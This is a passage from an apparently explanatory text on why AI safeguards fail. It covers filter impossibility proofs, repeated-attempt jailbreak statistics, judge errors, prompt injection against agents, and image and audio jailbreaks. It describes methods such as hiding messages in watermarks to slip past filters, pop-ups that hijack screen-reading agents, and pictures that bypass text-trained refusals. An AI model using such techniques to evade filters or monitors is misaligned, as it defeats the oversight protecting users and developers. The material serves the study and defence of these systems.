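Developers can also restrict what users may type. If the bookshop's chatbot accepted only 50 fixed questions, the prompts would vary too little for an attacker to hide a message in them. The developer could check all 50 answers in advance, but customers could not ask anything else.

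A less drastic filter rewrites each prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this filter can also fail, because an attacker can hide the message in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The proof assumes that the watermark survives the filter's edits and that the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Nobody can yet make a watermark that survives every possible edit, so heavy rewriting may still work, though it is more likely to change what an honest user asked.

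Other impossibility theorems have similar exceptions. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns wrappers around a model that are continuous and preserve the model's usefulness. "Continuous" roughly means that a small change in a prompt causes only a small change in how the wrapper treats it. The theorems do not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, combinations of defences, human review or discontinuous filters, which seem to include guard classifiers with a threshold. The paper warns against concluding that defence is futile.

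### Outputs that no program can always judge

More computing power for the filter would solve the problem that time-lock puzzles create, at least when the model does not cooperate with the attacker. But Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some filtering problems remain unsolvable however much computing power the filter has. Their argument concerns rules about what an output means or does, not which words it contains.

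Language models can write programs, and a developer may want to block harmful ones. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that every question about what programs compute is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot writes programs for its customers, and a filter has to block any program that prints a novel's ending. One program runs a long calculation and prints the ending only if the calculation finishes. To judge it correctly, the filter has to know whether the calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all calculations.

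*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if and only if the rule that separates them is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, any filter that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The researchers stress that this result does not make filters useless.

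Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because their inputs, outputs and memories are bounded. If replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a filter could in principle contain a complete list of the forbidden ones. Compiling that list might be infeasible in practice, but undecidability alone does not prove that it is. A developer can also require every program the filter checks to stop within a known number of steps, so that the filter can run it and see what it does.

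Undecidability also sets no minimum on the *average* error. Some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in this collection never passes a forbidden text and wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter exists for any rule and any pattern of use, though for an undecidable rule no single method can build one from every such collection. If a filter does let some forbidden texts through, a low average error is weak evidence that it will withstand attackers, because they search for the texts it gets wrong.

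Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that, unlike their first, applies to replies of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its replies in any way the user specifies, and that an encoded harmful text counts as harmful if the user can decode it. A filter that does not know the code cannot rule out that a harmless-looking reply encodes a harmful one. They prove that, under these assumptions, a consistent filter must forbid every reply or none.

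This argument assumes that the filter sees only the reply. A filter that also reads the prompt might notice the request for a code, and the researchers acknowledge that their strict result does not cover this case. Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers filters that see the prompt and doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret code, but it requires a specially chosen measure of harm.

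Exact enforcement is sometimes easier if the system waits until a program tries to act. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor can block an email to a stranger when the program tries to send it, so it does not have to predict whether the program ever will. This does not help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor then has to judge the text before anyone reads it.

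## Random outputs and repeated attempts

A language model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply when the same prompt is sent again. A monitor that enforces a ban on listed actions, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same action. Because an attacker can resend a prompt without any new technique, the risk depends on how small the model's chance of failure is compared with the number of tries the attacker can make.

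### Sampling and temperature

The probability of each possible next token depends on a score that the model gives it and on the temperature, T:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i. For any two tokens, the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T.

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot how a novel ends. At temperature 1, the first token of the reply begins a refusal 99% of the time and an answer 1% of the time, so the odds of a refusal are 99 to 1. The odds rise to 99² to 1, or 9,801 to 1, at temperature 0.5 and fall to about 10 to 1 at temperature 2. The customer's first try will probably end in a refusal at any of these settings, so one refusal is little evidence of which setting the chatbot uses. A single refusal rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%.

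Temperature 0, the lowest setting, in principle removes the randomness, but the chatbot can still fail. If the most likely reply to some prompt gives away the ending, the chatbot will give it away every time, and an attacker can look for such a prompt.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models change their refusals when a harmful request is repeated. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got replies with different labels. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of such requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

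A lower temperature made the models more consistent. At temperature 0, labels varied across the five replies for an average of 7.8% of requests, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. But even at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the processors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Overall, the models gave the fewest full answers at temperature 1, perhaps because more of those replies were incoherent.

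Refusals were least consistent for requests that developers themselves might argue about. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label. By this measure, 89.3% of 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of 15 involving self-harm. This fits the earlier description of refusal as a learned boundary, with prompts near the boundary having intermediate probabilities of refusal.

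### The chance of at least one failure

Let p be the probability that one reply to a particular request is a failure. The reply is then safe with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent and p stays the same, the probability that k replies are all safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance under 1%, p must be below 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about one in 100,000. The safety training in an earlier example cut harmful replies from 40% to 0.08%. At that rate, a model would still have a 55% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in a thousand tries.

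When k × p is small, the formula gives almost exactly k × p. If failures become ten times rarer, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps the defender, but testing for it is laborious. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 safe replies in a row to the same request.

A developer also has to worry about failures spread over many different requests. If their failure rates are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and each user asks once, the chance of at least one failure somewhere is

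1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million requests have a 63% chance of causing at least one. A test of a thousand requests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests. They used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely each request was to produce a particular harmful answer. This let them measure rates far too small to show up in a few hundred sampled replies. They took the ten riskiest requests in the small test, fitted a line relating risk to the number of requests, and extended it to larger numbers.

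When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure rate among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true rate. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but a tenfold error matters a great deal. For example, raising the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the chance of at least one failure in a thousand tries from about 10% to 63%. The forecasts also assume that the test requests resemble real ones and that attackers do not adapt.

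### Why averages behave differently

Most tests report an average over many requests, and the average does not follow the formula for a single request. Suppose half the requests in a test fail 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time. The table shows the share of requests that have failed at least once after a given number of tries. The last column shows what that share would be if every request failed at the average rate, about 5%.

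| Tries per request | Requests that fail at 10% | Requests that fail at 0.01% | All requests | If all failed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 10% | 55% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 63% | 82% | about 100% |

After 100 tries, the safeguards have failed on nearly all the easy requests and almost none of the hard ones. The average failure rate then barely changes over the next several hundred tries. A tester who stopped there might think half the requests were safe, when the safeguards only take longer to fail on them.

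*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why, in earlier experiments, the average success rate across requests approached 100% much more slowly with repeated attempts than the single-request formula suggests. The share of requests for which all k attempts had failed roughly followed a power law, a × k^(−b), where a and b are constants. For a single request, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law.

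A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose each request has its own probability p of failure on each try, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of requests with no failures after k tries is then the area under the curve (1 − p)ᵏ from p = 0 to p = 1, which is 1/(k + 1). That share is 1% after 99 tries and 0.1% after 999, and each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many tries. By contrast, a request that fails half the time has less than a one in a billion billion chance of no failures in 99 tries.

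The decline is slow because requests with tiny failure rates make up more and more of the survivors. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with failure rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is very small. The converse also holds under mild conditions. A smaller b means more requests have failure rates near zero. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries only halve the number of survivors.

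The researchers checked this against earlier data from text, image and audio jailbreaks of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged across requests, this chance followed a power law for most of the models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because it was easier to jailbreak. Attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of tries, and too few requests were resistant enough to slow the fall in the average.

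When the share of requests still blocked falls slowly over repeated attempts, how reassuring that is depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one particular answer faces the failure rate of that request, whatever the average. But if any of a thousand harmful answers would do, the attacker will succeed through the requests that are easiest to get past the safeguards, which takes few attempts.

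### Whether the average really follows a power law

The exact shape of the curve matters to developers who want to predict what a million tries would achieve without making them. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the curve is not a power law. The experiments used five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request. Under a power law, the exponent b would stay the same as the number of tries grew, but the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. Doubling the tries removes about 7% of the surviving requests when the exponent is 0.1 and three-quarters of them when it is 2.

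Biroli explains the drift by assuming that the logarithms of the failure rates roughly follow a normal distribution. Such a distribution contains fewer extremely resistant requests than a power law needs, so the number of requests that have resisted every attempt falls faster and faster. A power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will then overestimate how many requests still resist after many more.

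Halder and colleagues had reported that the average eventually shifts from a power-law to an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited size of the test sets. Once nearly every request in a set has failed, the average depends on the single most resistant one, whose chance of holding out falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the requests, the shift came later in larger subsets, as expected if set size is the cause.

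Biroli also fitted rival formulas to results from at most 100 variations and used them to predict survival up to 10,000 variations. On two Qwen models, the new formula was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. A formula by Feng and colleagues, which implies a power law with a fixed exponent, was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. This is good evidence against a fixed exponent for those models. However, most of the experiments varied requests by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which users of a commercial service cannot do. Biroli did find a similar pattern when changing characters in the text instead.

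Both accounts treat each request as failing at its own rate, and both derive the average from the spread of those rates. They disagree about how many requests have extremely low rates. The spread may differ between the commercial models in the data that Schaeffer and colleagues used and Biroli's smaller models. Extremely low rates are also hard to measure directly, because a request that fails one time in a million has only a 1% chance of failing at all in 10,000 tries. Any forecast far beyond the number of tries actually made therefore depends heavily on an assumption about requests that have never failed in testing.

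### Judges make more mistakes when they see more replies

All these rates depend on a judge that decides which replies are failures, and repeated attempts give both the model and the judge more chances to err. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of safe replies, a model that never fails will still appear to have failed on a request with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ after k replies. With f at 1% and 100 replies per request, that is 63% of the requests. Missed failures distort the rates less. If the judge recognises only half of the real failures, it takes roughly twice as many tries to record one.

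Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. A request counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of its 100 replies was judged a success.

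The attacker's measured success rate on the 50 requests was 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% with a classifier trained on human judgements, 50% with a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing a reply was, and about 42% with an informal manual review. The refusal-phrase check counted any reply that lacked a listed phrase as a success, including some incoherent text that merely contained words from the request.

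With one reply per request, all three automated judges had given the same model an attack success rate of 0%, but that does not rule out rare successes. If every request had the same chance of success, 42% after 100 replies would correspond to about 0.5% per reply. At that rate, a test with one reply to each of 50 requests would find no successful attacks about three times in four.

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful replies improbable without ruling them out. The manual figure is only a rough guide because it is based on one researcher's subjective criteria. But it is far enough above zero that judges' errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

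Biroli found an even larger disagreement. On the same replies, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. People who reviewed a sample without knowing the verdicts agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Of the replies they reviewed that both judges had passed, they considered 3% harmful, with a margin of error from 1% to 9%. Because both judges passed the great majority of replies, they may have missed more harmful replies than they caught.

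Some judges label identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and Larsen's judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests. On identical replies from Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only 1 request in 643, so a judge's reliability on one model's replies is a poor guide to its reliability on another's.

Researchers have also recommended how many replies to sample. Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label of three replies matched the majority of all 20 for 95% of requests. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested several small models and found that a single reply underestimated how often jailbreaks worked, but that the gains from further sampling levelled off by three to five replies. These numbers are reasonable for estimating how a model *usually* responds but much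 too small for finding rare failures, since five replies have only a 0.5% chance of revealing a failure that happens one time in a thousand. The levelling off may be temporary, like the flat stretch in the table, where the easy requests have failed and the hard ones have not yet.

### Repeated prompt injections

Repetition also helps attackers who plant instructions for an AI agent. In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of whether injections could make an agent carry out five unauthorised tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program and holding the user's files to ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

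If each task had a 57% chance of success on every try, five tries would have raised the average to almost 99%. The much smaller increase means that the injection usually worked on some tasks and rarely worked on others. A result from Nguyen and colleagues fits the same pattern. When they allowed one jailbreak method five replies per request instead of one, its success rate rose from 32% to 66%. Five independent tries at 32% would have given 85%.

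CAISI's testers raised their success rate more by improving the attack than by repeating it. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks for the model and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so none of these rates describes current models.

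A later competition tested 13 leading models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model. That averages about 19,000 attempts per model, so even a success rate of one in 19,000 would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The finding therefore shows that no model was immune, but not that any was easy to attack. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

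Some security specialists see randomness as a reason to doubt that prompt injection can be fully prevented. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first (LLM01:2025) in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2024) wrote that because chance is central to how the models work, "it is unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention".

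Randomness explains why an injection that failed yesterday may work today, but it is not the main source of the problem. An agent that always chose the most likely token still could not tell a genuine approval from a false one, and would make the same mistake every time.

OWASP (2026) has since replaced that list with a new edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in the new edition OWASP, like David C, advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to restrict what the model can do. OWASP still ranks prompt injection first, though it acknowledges that recorded incidents alone would not put this risk in the top ten. OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach public databases because security teams work hard to prevent them.

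### How far tries are independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice, attempts can depend on one another in ways that help either the attacker or the defender.

Biroli's experiments show that each wording of a request has its own chance of working, which applies to every reply to that wording. Suppose half of all wordings never work and the other half work 2% of the time. If a tester tries a hundred randomly chosen wordings once each, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the tester tries one randomly chosen wording a hundred times, the chance is only 43%, because that wording may be one that never works. A tester who repeats a single wording can therefore underestimate the risk.

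A guard classifier makes repeated attempts even less independent. It normally gives the same text the same score, so an input classifier that blocks a prompt once will keep blocking it when the attacker resends it. An output classifier scores a new reply each time, but the attacker benefits only if it misses a harmful one.

Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals can also make another refusal more likely, as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation. A more serious problem for the defender is that attackers learn from failed attempts. If each refusal helps the attacker choose the next prompt, p rises over time and the formula underestimates the danger.

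### Quotas, monitoring and bans

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also limit k. OWASP's 2026 list recommends quotas on how many requests one source can make in a given period, though to prevent excessive use and cost rather than jailbreaks. With p at 0.1%, a quota of 20 tries a day limits the chance of a failure to 2% a day. An attacker can still make 1,000 tries in 50 days, or in one day with 50 accounts, which raises the chance of at least one failure to 63%.

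Monitoring can do better, because a failed attempt may reveal the attacker. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and each unsuccessful try leads to a ban with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p at 0.1% and d at 10%, this is about 1%, even if the attacker keeps trying until banned. With d at 1%, it is about 9%. The monitor can miss most attempts as long as its chance of detecting each one is much higher than the attempt's chance of succeeding. Bans work less well if new accounts are easy to open. At a 1% chance of success per account, an attacker with about 70 accounts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

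Honest users also make many requests. If a monitor wrongly banned the user on one in every 10,000 legitimate requests, someone who made 5,000 such requests in a year would have a 39% chance of being banned. A company can reduce these mistakes by waiting for several suspicious requests before banning anyone, or by having a person review each case, but both give an attacker more tries.

Attackers must also recognise when an attempt has succeeded. Someone who asks for instructions they do not understand may be unable to pick out the one correct reply among a hundred, some of them incoherent. Repetition is therefore less useful for technical questions than a count of successful replies suggests. The difficulty of recognising success offers little protection against prompt injection, where the attacker can wait for a stolen file to arrive.

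Limits on accounts also work poorly against prompt injection, because the attacker does not need an account. A stranger who sends the same email to a thousand people gets a thousand tries, but each recipient's agent makes only one request, so a quota for each user would not stop the attack. A provider might still notice the same text arriving in many places. If an attacker can download a model's weights and run the model privately, no provider can count the tries.

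Larsen, Biroli and Nguyen and colleagues tested repeated attempts against models without quotas or bans, so their results do not show how well repetition would work against a monitored service.

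## Images, audio and other inputs beyond text

Many language models now accept pictures, speech and video, and some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. A hostile instruction can arrive through any of these. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection lists this risk. Such inputs are harder to filter than text because they can vary almost continuously, most safety data is text, and the filter may not receive the same input as the model.

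### How a picture or a sound becomes tokens

A language model looks up each text token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. Pictures have no entries in that table, so developers usually add a second network, called an encoder, that turns a picture into similar lists. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this process in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The software divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 square patches, and the encoder computes a list of numbers for each. Averaging the lists for neighbouring patches leaves 256, and a learned conversion gives each the same length as a text embedding. These "soft tokens" then go among the embeddings of the surrounding words, as *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) explains for a related model.

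Sound works in much the same way. One version of Gemma 4 splits a recording into 40-millisecond pieces and turns each into one token, so ten seconds of speech becomes 250 tokens. According to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), this version has no separate speech encoder. A simple conversion puts the raw sound into the shared space, and the model's own layers process it from there. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) found that these layers represent acoustic details first, then speech sounds, then words, and finally the meaning of the sentence.

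A model can answer a spoken question much as it answers a typed one. But it represents each text token with a list of numbers from a fixed table, whereas a visual or audio token can be almost any list of numbers. A picture may therefore put the model into internal states that no ordinary sentence would produce.

### A nearly continuous input space

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, each from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, so the image has 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants, or about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰. Nearly all of them would look like the original to a person. There are far fewer strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, about 10¹⁰⁰, but no training set could cover a noticeable share of either.

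These numbers alone do not prove that a classifier is vulnerable. For example, a classifier might check only whether a picture's average brightness is above 128. If the average is 200, every variant has an average between 192 and 208, so none changes the verdict. Such large numbers are also not unique to images, since text prompts of about 37,000 tokens have as many variants as the picture, and many models accept longer prompts.

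Continuity matters more than size because it makes attacks easier to find by automated search, as it does with image classifiers. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed how much difference this made at the time. Two automated text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a small chat model trained to avoid toxic language. The researchers then tried the attacks on GPT-2, an older model, using problems they knew had solutions. The better attack solved only 11% of them, so its failures against Vicuna were poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

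By altering pictures, the researchers made all four models they tested produce a chosen toxic phrase every time. The models were small and open, and the researchers had full access to them. The average change needed to a picture was 0.86 for a model called LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others, on the same measure of distance. The researchers call this a tenfold difference, but these averages differ by a factor of three to five. All four models accept an enormous range of pictures, so the size of that range cannot explain why LLaVA was so much easier to attack.

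### Refusals learned from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) notes that safety training on text is standard, while unsafe examples that include pictures or video are much harder to collect. A model may therefore learn to refuse a typed request but not the same request in a photograph, an example of mismatched generalisation. The same shortage affects guard classifiers. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes two guards for pictures and text trained on only about 4,200 and 5,500 examples.

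In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how often models refused 972 harmful requests when each was presented as text alone and as a picture with text. The table shows the percentage each model refused.

| Model | Text alone | Picture with text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 |
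| LLaVA | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 |

To check whether the pictures had simply made the requests vaguer, the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to compare the two versions. Both judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent. They were also among the models under test, so they were not ideal judges. But when the open models failed to refuse a picture version, between 83% and 98% of their replies at least partly addressed the harmful request, so the models had usually understood it.

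The researchers also looked inside the four open models for the cause. Whether these models refuse a request depends heavily on how far their internal representation of it lies along one direction. When the researchers pushed the representations of harmless picture requests in that direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. Equally large pushes in the opposite direction or an unrelated one led them to refuse at most 18% of the time. The mechanism for refusing therefore still works when a request includes a picture, but many harmful requests no longer trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful requests passed the estimated threshold for refusal when they were given as text, but only 43% did when they included a picture.

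The gap therefore seems repairable. Further training that moved harmful picture requests past the threshold raised the average refusal rate of the four open models to 99% and reduced their general usefulness by less than 2%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that a refusal direction found using text alone raised one model's refusal rate for video jailbreaks by 59.4 percentage points. However, MMAligner is meant for requests that could also have been written as text, and does not cover harm that exists only in the picture.

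Safety guidance in a prompt is less reliable when the harmful request is in an image instead of text. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three models on 100 harmful requests with such guidance added. Moving the requests from text into images raised the attack success rate from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision.

Refusals seem to carry over better to speech. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in writing and aloud, in English and Chinese. Without a jailbreak, speaking an openly harmful request did not make models substantially less likely to refuse it. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of these requests in clear speech, compared with 82.5% in English text.

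The same model protected secrets such as account numbers and passwords much less well in speech, revealing them in 77.7% of tests with clear speech compared with 23.9% of written tests. The paper's figures show this weakness only in the two Gemini models, although the paper presents it as a general weakness of spoken input. The open models leaked secrets slightly less often in speech than in text, but did so more than 60% of the time in both. A developer therefore cannot use how well one safeguard carries over to speech to predict how well another will.

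### When the filter and the model receive different inputs

The simplest way to screen speech is to transcribe it and give the transcript to a text classifier. This can work well when the harm is in the words. In *AHELM* (2025), a comparison of audio models, OpenAI systems that transcribed speech before answering refused 98% to 99% of a set of spoken jailbreaks, and OpenAI models that processed the audio directly refused 97% to 99%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 53%. The jailbreaks were already public, so OpenAI may have defended against these particular attacks.

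A transcript leaves out who is speaking, how they sound and what is happening around them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a child asks how to use a power drill. The question is harmless from an adult, but a good assistant would send the child to a grown-up. In the tests with a child's voice, GPT-4o-Audio always answered directly, and Gemini-3-Pro took account of the voice only 39.5% of the time. Text models used for comparison responded appropriately in 92.5% of cases when a written note stated that the speaker was a child. These requests are not attacks, but a filter that receives only the transcript has the same difficulty judging them as it would judging "Send the report to Anna" without knowing who sent it.

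The model may also receive a different picture from the one the filter checked, because software often shrinks large pictures before the model processes them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a published case in which instructions became visible only after this shrinking. It also cites one in which a browser's AI read text too faint for people to notice.

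The same file can reach two systems in different forms. Gemma 3 turns a picture into 256 tokens, while the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists token limits from 70 to 1,120. Small print that is legible to one encoder may be lost in another. A developer could avoid this by giving the filter the model's own encoder and the same resized picture. But the two systems might then be more likely to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the case for a separate filter.

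A filter that checks each input separately can also miss a request that depends on several inputs. Suppose a customer sends the bookshop's chatbot a photograph of a novel's cover and asks, "Does he survive?" The photograph is harmless and the question is vague, but together they amount to a request for the ending. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard that judges any combination of text, pictures, video and sound. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained another on 181,000 examples across the same four types, and report that it outperformed earlier guards on a range of tests. Such classifiers no longer depend on a transcript and can consider the photograph and the question together. But they still learn what to block from examples, and there are far more combinations of inputs to cover than types of input.

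### Agents that read screens

An agent that works from screenshots may lack information that the browser has. Zhang and colleagues built test pages on which a pop-up showed an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a page or download that the attacker controlled. The destination was in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a filter that examined only the screenshot could not check where the button led.

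The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Without a defence, the fixed pop-ups led them to complete the attacker's goal, such as downloading a file, in about 90% of runs. The researchers then tested 21 defence setups, covering agents that used only screenshots and agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links. When an automated attacker could revise the pop-ups in response to each defence, attacks succeeded 92% of the time on average. One detector had reduced the success of fixed attacks to 16% on one type of agent and 24% on the other, but revised attacks succeeded 81% and 78% of the time.

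Retraining another detector on the attack pages cut the attack success rate to zero, but it also raised the share of harmless pop-ups flagged from about 1% to 39% on one type of agent and 77% on the other. The zero success rate was measured on a fixed set of pages, so it is weak evidence of how well the retrained detector would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

A filter that checks whether images look fake is unlikely to reliably separate attacks from ordinary screens. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps and found all of them vulnerable to instructions planted in content from other users. How realistic a planted item looked did not predict whether it worked.

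Leading commercial models have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, an attack failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two settings also used different tasks and tools, so screenshots may explain only part of the gap.

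*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that single attempts to attack a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, during computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for such scenarios would be below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Screen-reading agents can therefore be harder to hijack than the small open ones.

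### Whether image attacks work on other models

Most attackers cannot obtain the weights of a commercial model, but they could prepare a picture using an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Adversarial examples for image classifiers often transfer between models in this way. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. They adjusted a single picture until it made a model answer many different harmful requests. This always succeeded on the model under attack, but the picture had little or no effect on other models, even when they shared the same image encoder or language model. A picture prepared against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none of the others.

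In these tests, attack pictures transferred only between nearly identical models. A picture made to attack one model also worked on versions of that model trained with some additional data, raising a score for how harmful and useful the replies were from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%. Pictures made to attack eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well on most targets as a direct attack. A company that slightly retrains a public model may therefore get less protection from keeping its weights secret than a company that trains a model from scratch.

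*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that image jailbreaks often fail to transfer because models share the same written language but each develops its own internal representations, and an image acts more like a direct disturbance of those representations than like a message. The researchers found text jailbreaks that did transfer between models from a family on which image jailbreaks had failed. Schaeffer and colleagues report that serious efforts to find transferable image attacks mostly failed, but they stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible.

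Their result also concerns pictures whose effect depends on fine adjustments to the pixels. A picture that contains readable words can work on any model that reads them. Zhang and colleagues prepared pop-ups against agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B, then showed them unchanged to agents running on two other models. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%, compared with 97% and 98% for the original agents on the same pages. Even unrevised pop-ups worked about nine times in ten on the original agents, so the attack probably relied on a weakness that many small agents share. An attacker who uses readable instructions may therefore not need the target's weights, or even a chance to practise on the target.

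## Deployed classifiers: what they catch, miss and wrongly block

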